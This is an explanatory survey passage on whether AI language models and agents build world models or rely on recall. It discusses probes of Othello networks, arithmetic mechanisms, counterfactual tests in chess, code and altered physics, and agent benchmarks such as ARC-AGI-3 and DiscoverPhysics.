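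The two replies agree fairly well. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83% of the variance, so both groups found an approximate signal for force in networks with a long context, but not an exact law. Vafa's result still matters in practice because companies often fine-tune general models on their own data, and a law that disappears during fine-tuning is of little use to them.

### A small test of general language models

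None of these networks were trained on text, whereas a general language model's training text includes Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three such language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and the size of the force at 10 of them, labelled only as an "outcome". The models had to predict the remaining values. Most of their predictions for the five solar systems were poor.

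Someone who guessed that the outcome was gravity would need only one example, because force times distance squared is constant throughout an orbit. The models therefore probably failed to recognise that a familiar law applied. That weakness matters for engineering, but the test was small, the models had to write out hundreds of numbers, and newer models have since replaced all three. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa stresses that the study tests only whether models have progressed from prediction to world models so far, not whether they can.

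### Othello boards and readable states

Another line of research looks for a representation of a system's state inside the network. The standard example is Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In the original study, published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues gave a network lists of moves without showing it the board. According to *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), Li's group could read the board from the network's internal numbers, and editing those numbers changed the predicted moves. Neel Nanda's group then showed that a linear readout is enough if it codes each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned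 the layout of the board.

The editing step is essential because a network may not use a state that researchers can read from it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats several published readout studies of language models, but replaces the models' internal numbers with *static embeddings*, which are fixed lists of numbers, one list per word, that reflect which words tend to occur together. These embeddings carry no information about the sentence at hand, yet they passed the controls that the original studies had used to rule out word associations as an explanation. The reanalysis did not include Othello. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats intervention as an important check on whether a network uses a state. Researchers change the internal state and see whether the output changes to match. The Othello networks pass this check, and so do two learned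 simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026).

Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, for example, a player removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. The networks used much the same internal board for both versions, and a readout fitted to ordinary Othello could edit the variant's board almost as well as one fitted to the variant. When an opening sequence was legal in both versions but led to different boards, a small part of the network's middle layers determined which rules it applied, and the researchers could switch it from one set to the other. A modified plant presents a similar ambiguity, but it may have no record comparable to the 20 million games the networks trained on under each set of rules.

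The inductive bias probe gives less favourable results for Othello. Vafa's transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. Its training task required it only to identify the allowed next moves, and it was especially likely to confuse boards where those moves were the same. Its training still helped with other questions about the board. After fine-tuning, it correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that started from random weights.

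So the network has learned a good deal about the board, but its knowledge is skewed towards the one question it was trained to answer. In a plant, two states can require the same next action and still differ in how close they are to failure. Unlike a board game, a plant is also open-ended and noisy, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that tracking an Othello board does not guarantee that a model could track such a world.

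### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Researchers use arithmetic to study how general language models carry out a procedure with exact rules. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that these models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and no single algorithm produces the answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds more structure, with separate groups of neurons for different digit positions in the result.

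Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92, while another computes from the last digits that it must end in 5. Neither pathway is a full method of addition, but together they give 95.

Such mechanisms can be quite general. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that models use the same small set of neurons for sums written in symbols, in code and as word problems. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht and colleagues traced several kinds of addition in the model Llama-3.1-8B to the same 28 neurons. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers convert this to February. The model answered only about 81% of month questions and 92% of weekday questions correctly, so a shared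 mechanism does not guarantee a correct answer.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that language models contain many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can support, replace or drown out one another. They argue that it is unsafe to infer from a language model's good explanation of a subject that the model can also diagnose and predict, though this inference usually holds for people. On their account, a model could correctly explain why Euler's formula fails for short columns and still apply the formula to a short column during a long calculation, because different mechanisms produce the two outputs.

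In another case, the model's internal steps were sound. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked what other symptom to check for. Its answer, visual disturbances, depended on an internal representation of preeclampsia, a condition the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model's answer changed to a symptom of a rival diagnosis. The model had therefore inferred a cause, as fault diagnosis requires, instead of matching symptoms directly to other symptoms. However, the evidence covers only one type of case and gives little indication of how often the model works this way.

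### City routes with detours

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and others trained transformers on routes through a city and then forced them to take detours. A network trained on shortest routes reached its destination 99% of the time without detours, but only about two thirds of the time when each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal one. A network trained on random walks still arrived about three quarters of the time when the chance of a random detour was 75%, probably because its training had covered many more unusual positions.

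*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a network's internals during this kind of test. At each step, with 75% probability, the researchers forced the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, provided that the goal could still be reached. The network stopped at the goal on 63.6% of 10,000 rides, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped somewhere else on 10.7%.

A single forced move did not immediately disrupt the network's internal record of its position. Repeated forced moves led to long, improbable rides far from the goal, where the signal that updates this record grew weaker. When the researchers corrected the record, the network recovered. The network therefore had a usable map, but its record of its position on the map had become wrong. A series of faults in a plant could cause the same kind of failure.

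### Language models as simulators of text worlds

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as world models, training them to predict how a text-based environment responds to an agent's action, such as opening a fridge in a simulated house. In the household environment, ALFWorld, the fine-tuned Qwen model's predictions matched the actual response exactly in 99.9% of cases. The best general model without fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 77% when given three examples.

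The researchers also tested whether whole plans would carry over from the model's simulation to the real ALFWorld program. An agent carried out a task in the simulation, and they replayed its actions in ALFWorld. In rooms with new layouts, the replayed plans succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 54% for agents that worked in ALFWorld from the start. With room types or layouts absent from training, the figures were 55% and 57%. The model had evidently learned rules that apply beyond the rooms in its training data.

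Two features of the test made this easier. The model received a full description of the initial state, including the contents of closed cupboards, so it had to track changes but not infer anything hidden. The rules also stayed the same, since a fridge opens the same way in every kitchen. In terms of the column example, the rooms had new values and combinations but no new mechanism. Results were weaker in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to invent search results. Plans made in the model's simulation succeeded in the shop about two thirds as often as plans made in the shop itself. For one agent, GPT-4o, supplying real search results at the start closed almost all of the gap.

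The simulation was also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from the one that generated its training data. In a science laboratory environment, when the model was trained only on GPT-4o's actions, the weaker GPT-4o-mini's replayed plans succeeded half as often as its real attempts. With the same amount of training data drawn from four different agents, the ratio rose to 81%. A plant simulator trained on records of skilled operators could likewise be least reliable when someone did something unusual.

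## Familiar problems with the rules changed

Unlike the household simulations, counterfactual tasks change the rules. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base 9, where each column holds the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine. A model that has only memorised sums will answer 81 both times, while one that works through column addition has to change just one step.

If a model does well on the usual version of a task and badly on an equally hard altered version, recall must explain part of its usual score. However, it is difficult to establish that the two versions are equally hard. People also make more mistakes when doing arithmetic in base 9, so an experimenter needs a human comparison or some other measure of the added difficulty. The experimenter must also check that the model understood the new rule, and that the altered question is not harder for an incidental reason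 such as longer text or larger numbers. Even then, a lower score does not mean that the model can only recall, because a model that still does much better than chance on the altered version has some procedure that carries over.

### Altered sums and word problems

The method is best known from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues released in 2023. They altered eleven tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess. Models of the time generally did better than chance on the altered versions, but clearly worse than on the usual ones.

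In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues applied a milder form of the idea in a test called GSM-Symbolic. They generated 50 variants of each of 100 school word problems from a public benchmark by changing the names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a harsher version, adding one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by as much as 65%.

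The conclusion from the milder version has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 models changed significantly. The variants contained larger numbers than the original problems, and after allowing for this, only 4 of the 8 changes remained significant. One small model, phi-2, lost accuracy when it worked in words but not when it wrote Python code to do the sums, which suggests that arithmetic was its weakness. For two other models, the only explanation they found was learned patterns. But with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points is hard to detect, and every retested model had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

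The effect of the misleading clause is more robust. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares it with the effect of neutral filler. Filler without digits made no measurable difference, so longer text is not the cause. Filler that contained a number lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the model wrote out its steps, roughly half the effect of the misleading clause. Engineering documents contain many numbers that are irrelevant to the question being asked.

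*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 graded tests for four models from 2024 and 2025. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and layout changes well. All four did poorly when a problem had an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of objecting. They were much better at refusing questions that lacked essential information. A failed sensor can create an impossible premise, for example by reporting that a tank is 120% full.

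These tests mostly leave the rules unchanged, but *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) changes them. It reports that the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the stated rules contradicted known facts. A 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models' written steps showed them returning to the memorised facts, which the scores alone could not establish because harder questions could also have lowered them.

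Evidence on larger and newer models is more fragmentary. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of single competition problems, including one on which GPT-5.2's score fell from 100% to 60% when the problem was reworded without changing its meaning. The organisers chose these examples to show that such failures exist, so they can't be used to estimate the average effect. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models on 220 open questions about altered worlds, such as one in which smartphones never became common. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1%. The questions had no ordinary versions for comparison, so the shortfall cannot be attributed to recall. GPT-5.4, which comes from the same developer as GPT-5.5, judged the answers.

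### Programming in obscure languages

The contrast is sharper in programming, where the same problem can be set in a common language or a very rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five rare languages, the highest score was 11.2%, even though the prompt included the language's documentation. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public repositories as each of these languages.

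These languages are rare, but programmers also designed them to be awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands that operate on a strip of memory, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. A good Python programmer with a manual would also struggle, so the gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

The gap also shrinks when a model has tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, a follow-up with four of the languages, agents could edit files and run their programs. Their scores spanned 88 percentage points, so the best agent scored at least 88%. The two strongest, based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often avoided writing in the rare language directly by writing a Python program that generated the code. On the original test, GPT-5.4 had scored no more than 11.2% in any language. The agents had turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and they could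 run the result to see whether it worked. An engineer could accept that approach where a solver or a test rig can check the output.

### Chess positions that no game would produce

Chess makes it possible to vary familiarity while the rules stay fixed. In a study first posted in January 2026, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, graded positions by how much relevant material a model has probably seen. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

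- *Well-known positions* occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- *Near positions* arise after each side makes ten random legal moves from the start. They are absent from the database but still resemble openings.
- *Random positions* have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess engine then measured how much value the move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. The table shows the results for GPT-5 with two amounts of reasoning.

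| Positions | Illegal moves, minimal reasoning | Illegal moves, moderate reasoning | Average loss on legal moves, minimal | Average loss on legal moves, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 3.0% | 0% | 26 | 9 |
| Near | 21.0% | 0% | 292 | 70 |
| Random | 65.0% | 12.4% | 537 | 186 |

Other companies' models showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. The share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in well-known positions to 51.6% in random ones for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 2.2% to 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 72.0% figure includes answers that hit a length limit. Without them, it is 54.3%.

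Random positions may be harder to play well, so the loss figures are weak evidence about recall. Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. But the player to move is in check in 54% of the random positions and 0.4% of the well-known ones. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal.

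Check accounts for nearly all of GPT-5's remaining errors. With moderate reasoning, it made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check, and in only 0.9% of the others. It had trouble with the rule that a player must get out of check, but it still moved the pieces correctly in most cases. Weaker models made more illegal moves in random positions even when all checks were excluded. GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% in near positions to 51.7% in random ones.

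The study did not compare the models with people. It cites an experiment in which people looking for checks in an unfamiliar notation made errors less than 1% of the time, but looking for checks is simpler than choosing a legal move.

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in well-known positions, 85% in near ones and 65% in random ones, with an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. It used about 3,400 tokens for a well-known position and 17,000 for a random one. Pleiss and colleagues divide the improvement by the tokens and find that each 1,000 tokens gave a 22.5% improvement in well-known positions but only 3.8% in random ones. They conclude that this kind of reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

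That conclusion goes too far. Most of the decline comes from dividing by the amount the model wrote, which was five times as much for random positions, and any player would need longer for those. The total improvement was larger in near positions than in well-known ones. Better retrieval alone is also unlikely to explain the fall in illegal moves from 65% to 12% on boards that resemble nothing in the records. The results do show that a model with little room to reason is unreliable on unfamiliar positions, even when it knows all the rules.

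### Physics in three parallel worlds

Chess players at least know the rules. In July 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, asked models to find altered laws of physics from written observations and then apply them. The study covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds:

- In the *F = mv* world, a push determines an object's speed, whereas in ordinary physics it determines the acceleration. A block moves at full speed the moment someone pushes it and stops the moment they let go.
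- *Aristotelian mechanics* is a historical theory in which heavy things fall faster, smoke and flame naturally rise, and the heavens follow rules of their own.
- In *Decay World*, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, without friction or any other cause.

Each trial has four stages. In the first, *induction*, the model reads 10 to 12 everyday observations and proposes rules that explain them, without using words such as "acceleration" or "energy". In *formulation*, it rewrites the rules so that someone else could use them. In *prediction*, it applies them to new situations. In *review*, it checks its earlier work for mistakes. Every stage begins in a fresh session that receives only the text of earlier answers, so the model cannot rely on reasoning it did not write down.

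A trial passes only if the first three stages all pass, including every prediction. In the first two worlds, the rules must also be concise and well organised. Each model had five trials per world.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

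These totals understate how much physics the models got right. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 passed the first three stages every time and failed three trials only because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised. If the trials were judged on content alone, the total for that world would be 9 of 15. Zhang reports that Gemini reintroduced ordinary mechanics in four of its five inductions, yet its predictions passed in three of those four trials. The prediction session had access only to the rewritten rules, so those rules must have contained much of the right physics.

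A different problem arises in the Aristotelian world, where one question is about a feather in a glass chamber with all the air removed. In one trial, Claude predicted that the feather would fall straight down, which was marked wrong. The expected answer is that such a chamber cannot exist, because Aristotle denied that a vacuum was possible. None of the 12 observations mentions a vacuum, so a model would find that answer more easily by recognising the theory and recalling what Aristotle thought, even though the test is meant to exclude that ability.

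### The right direction and the wrong ratio

The clearest pattern came from Decay World, where all 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction (swings got smaller, tea cooled, wheels slowed and orbits shrank), but only 37 had the right size. Zhang found that in the other 23, the models reverted to relations from ordinary physics, most often by assuming that energy is what decays and calculating the measured quantity from it.

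One of the questions shows how this works. A flywheel starts at 200 radians per second, and the model must predict its speed after 100 seconds. The world's rule applies directly to the speed:

200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 73 radians per second

In ordinary physics, a flywheel's energy is proportional to the square of its speed. Suppose a model lets the energy shrink by 1% per second instead. After 100 seconds, 36.6% of the energy remains. The speed is then the square root of 0.366, or 60.5%, of its original value:

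200 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 121 radians per second

The wheel slows down in both calculations, so a reader who checked only the direction of the change would accept either answer. The second answer is two thirds too high but looks as reasonable as the first.

The observations rule out the energy account because no single rate of energy loss fits both a spinning top and sealed water. The top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds, which fits a 1% loss of speed per second. A 1% loss of energy per second would leave it at about 78. Doubling the energy loss to roughly 2% per second would match the top but not the water, which cools from 353 to 319 kelvin in 10 seconds. Temperature is roughly proportional to thermal energy, so at that rate the water would have reached 289 kelvin.

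None of the 45 numerical predictions in the F = mv world contained this error. A single altered equation in one field seems easier to apply consistently than a rule that spans mechanics, heat and rotation. In the induction stage of Decay World, too, the most common failure was to describe each kind of decay without stating that one rate governs them all. Engineers face a similar demand when a plant modification affects mechanical, thermal and electrical behaviour at once.

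Some of the 23 wrong ratios may be defensible, however. Zhang stipulates that the rest of ordinary mechanics still holds. Under ordinary gravity, an object in a smaller orbit moves faster, but the decay rule makes its speed fall as the radius shrinks. A model that tried to reconcile the two could reasonably reach a different number for the orbit. The flywheel is a clearer case because the spinning top provides matching data.

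The score of 0 out of 15 also depends on the requirement that every part of a trial be right. A model that gets 62% of its numerical predictions right, independently of one another, would get all four in a trial right only about 14% of the time, or in about two trials out of 15, before counting any failures in the earlier stages.

### Reviewing their own work

The models usually missed these mistakes afterwards. Among trials with an error in the first three stages, the review wrongly reported no error in 5 of 6 for F = mv, 7 of 9 for Aristotelian mechanics and 10 of 15 for Decay World.

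The review session did not receive the original observations, so it could not compare the rules with them. It could still have detected a prediction that contradicted the rules, such as 121 radians per second for the flywheel. Zhang counts only trials with errors, so the count does not show how often a review would raise a false alarm. Even so, an engineer should not treat a model's approval of its own analysis as an independent check.

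The study is small and has one author. Zhang describes the results as patterns in 45 trials and does not claim they rank the models reliably. One Claude model and one GPT model judged the answers, although both families were also under test. A human settled their disagreements, but nobody routinely checked the cases where they agreed. The judges' reliability also varied. In the first audited round of each world, the GPT judge agreed with the human in 14 of 17 disputed Aristotelian cases but in only 2 of 12 for F = mv. In Decay World, it sometimes reported forbidden words that did not appear in the answer.

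Zhang fixed the criteria before collecting data and published all the prompts, answers and verdicts, so others can judge the answers again. But the study has no human comparison, and a physics student might well make the same mistake with the flywheel. Developers have since released stronger models, so the pass rates no longer show what the best models can do. The models also worked from a fixed list of observations, so they could not test a rule by spinning a second top at a different speed, as an agent could in a world it explores by experiment.

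## Unknown worlds that a model must explore

An agent that chooses its own experiments works more like an engineer investigating an unfamiliar machine. Four recent tests place agents in simulated worlds whose rules they must discover by experiment. Scores range from 0% to 100%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on one test and 16.7% on another.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small computer games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols and avoided resemblances to existing games, so a player can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes and simple physics. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels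 combine the rules. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

The score measures how quickly a player learns. For each completed level it is

min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation tried each game on ten people and kept it if at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

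In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Such scores look worse than they are because the scoring squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's actions. In a five-level game the first level carries one fifteenth of the weight, so an agent that completed only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as people, would score 0.7%. That agent would still have learned almost nothing beyond the introductory levels.

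### Three misunderstandings

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and examines 160 replays to find the causes of the low scores. AI coding tools compared each run with a written solution, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was that a model learned what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth step that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these actions to reproduce a target pattern by turning the container and then dipping it.

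The models also interpreted new games as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Breakout, then wasted actions on moves that would make sense only in those games. This harmful recall resembles the slips back to ordinary physics in the written problems.

Sometimes a model completed a level with a wrong hypothesis about how it worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the hypothesis that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake, but the second required pushing and matching shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. An operator who restarts a pump and sees an alarm clear can similarly draw the wrong conclusion about why it cleared.

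Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct. It returned no reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate run that prompted it to explain itself.

### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of the harness

Scores rose quickly over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and later that month ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of scores for Astra on the same private games.

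| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and only the notes a model writes carry over to the next turn. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

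Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter, probably because Astra spent much of its effort in the standard harness rebuilding an understanding it had lost. On the games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter.

The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games and only lets the model keep more of its own work, so human insight doesn't explain the higher scores. Other harnesses can raise scores by supplying such insight. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness for three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another the model stayed at 0%.

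Differences between harnesses make comparisons between models unreliable. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a harness that discarded its reasoning after each action, and that OpenAI claimed a much better result with its own settings. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the widely repeated contrast between 7.8% for Sol and 99.9% for Astra compares two different tests. The harness also matters in engineering investigations, which can last for hours, so a test result applies to a model and its harness together. People outside OpenAI cannot read the reasoning that the better harness preserves, which is a drawback for anyone who must review the work.

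### A system model in symbols

In its visible notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which actions should follow. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" and lists, in order, changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another gives the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces. The Decoder had reported that Opus 5 also translated games into algebraic notation.

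In a third harness, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. These notes and programs amount to a system model, which Astra built while playing.

Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. Because the games' rules were unfamiliar, simple recall is a poor explanation of this result.

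More general recall is harder to rule out, because a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the correct colour numbering for those puzzles although nobody had supplied it. Outsiders can't tell how much Astra had practised on similar games. Astra still had to discover the rules of each private game, but it may have been familiar with the genre.

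ARC Prize does not call Astra's result proof of general intelligence. The games are *deterministic*, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and they have closed sets of rules and goals.

Other leading models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. It gives one figure per model without naming the harness, though its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's run with the Provider Adapter. Many cheaper models remain far behind. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 78.1% of the earlier static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scored 5.81% on the games, so a model that is good at finding a rule in given examples may still be bad at finding one by acting.

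### Experiments in strange physics

A player can win a game without stating its rules. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could also explain what they had found, using 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under unusual laws. In some worlds the force fades unusually fast with distance, or switches between attraction and repulsion over time. In others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones.

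The opening prompt tells the agent to find the law and warns that the physics may differ from ours. In each of up to 16 rounds, the agent can set up test particles and choose when to measure them. In most worlds it sets their starting positions and velocities, and in some it also sets their charges or masses. The simulator returns the resulting motion, with noise of about 5% added to the positions. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data.

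At the end, the agent submits a program that predicts the motion and a short explanation in words. To pass, it must meet two conditions:

- The program's mean squared error on new particles, divided by the variance of their positions, is below 0.1.
- The explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 against a rubric written by experts. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, does the marking.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
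|---|---|---|
| Worlds passed in one attempt | 26.4% | 21.7% |
| Worlds passed at least once in five attempts | 50.0% | 36.4% |
| Mean explanation score | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Typical prediction error | 0.01 | 0.002 |

None of the other nine models passed more than 4.5% of worlds in one attempt. The two best models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the experiments were chosen at random. This made little difference for the open models, which suggests that they were not learning much from their own choices.

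GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Opus 4.7, but the difference in their mean explanation scores is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 did explain the worlds better with two, four or eight rounds, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round while its prediction error continued to fall. Opus 4.7 improved on both measures up to the last round. Wiemann and colleagues infer that GPT-5.5 tends to choose a law early and then adjust its constants without reconsidering the law.

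### Predicting and explaining

On the 11 public worlds, GPT-5.5 met the accuracy requirement in 35 of 55 runs (64%). *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same model on what appear to be the same 11 worlds, and only 7.3% of its attempts met both requirements. The two sets of runs may differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-5.5 often predicted well without a satisfactory explanation. A flexible formula can fit the observed motion closely but be little help in predicting what would happen if someone removed a particle.

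The explanation mark is not fully reliable either. In one world the force comes from a *fractional Laplacian*, a variation on the mathematical operator in the usual equation for gravity. The open model Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square law with a constant of about 0.16, and its predictions were almost exact. The judge gave it 5 out of 10 because it had not named the operator and had supposedly missed that the force weakens more slowly with distance. But in two dimensions, the half-power version of this operator gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159, a value Wiemann and colleagues mention in their analysis of this world. Qwen3.5 therefore probably found the right law and deserved a higher mark.

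A model can also fail the accuracy test when it has the physics right. In another public world, four of five GPT-5.5 runs identified the correct force but failed when a test particle passed straight through the centre. The force becomes infinite there, and a calculation that doesn't handle this carefully throws the particle far away. An engineer would need to correct the program's numerical method, but not its physics.

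### Hidden causes and poorly chosen experiments

Both leading models failed most consistently in worlds with hidden structure. In a world with ten invisible particles, none of the failed runs proposed that anything was hidden. In some runs, Opus 4.7 strengthened the pull of the visible particles until the distant motions fitted. In one run, it measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion. In a world with three kinds of particle, one of which repels, every failed run submitted the same strength of attraction for all three. In two runs, Opus had worked out from the data that the particles differed but dismissed the finding as overfitting.

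An undetected leak in a cooling circuit is a similar problem. Each visible component can behave normally even though the totals don't balance. An analyst who adjusts a pump's assumed performance until the totals balance hides the leak.

Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to insufficient experimentation. Two runs by Opus 4.7 illustrate this in a world where the force reverses periodically. In one run, Opus noticed that the test particles' velocities oscillated, measured them over longer times and found the law within four rounds. In the other, it guessed from early data that the force was constant in time, then measured over shorter and shorter periods in which no reversal could appear. Each new measurement agreed with the wrong law and made the model more confident.

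The researchers also had Opus 4.7 classify all 50 runs on the public worlds that missed the accuracy requirement. Of GPT-5.5's 20 failures, nine occurred mainly because it did not consider the right kind of law, and eight mainly because of numerical trouble like that just described. Opus 4.7's 30 failures were more varied. In eight, its experiments could not separate rival explanations, and in five, its program did not match its verbal account. These counts are only a rough guide because Opus 4.7 was classifying its own runs as well as GPT-5.5's.

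Noise was less of an obstacle when there was more to measure. In a world with 26 particles, Opus 4.7 still explained the law well with 50% noise, because it detected the noise and planned experiments to reduce its effect. In a world with two particles, explanations became much worse once noise exceeded 20%.

### Keeping track of rival explanations

A better procedure can reduce some of these failures. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 maintain several competing causal models of each world. Before every experiment, the agent stated each model's prediction, and it chose experiments on which the predictions differed most. It then revised the models and checked the revisions against all earlier data. The share of attempts that passed rose from 7.3% to 56.4%, and the mean explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.75.

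In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) obtained a smaller gain with a running record of hypotheses, supporting and conflicting evidence, and open questions. With this record, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 15.2% of worlds in one attempt, up from 6.1%. Its prediction error fell to a tenth of the earlier value but its explanations did not improve, so record-keeping can help a model fit the data without helping it understand the cause.

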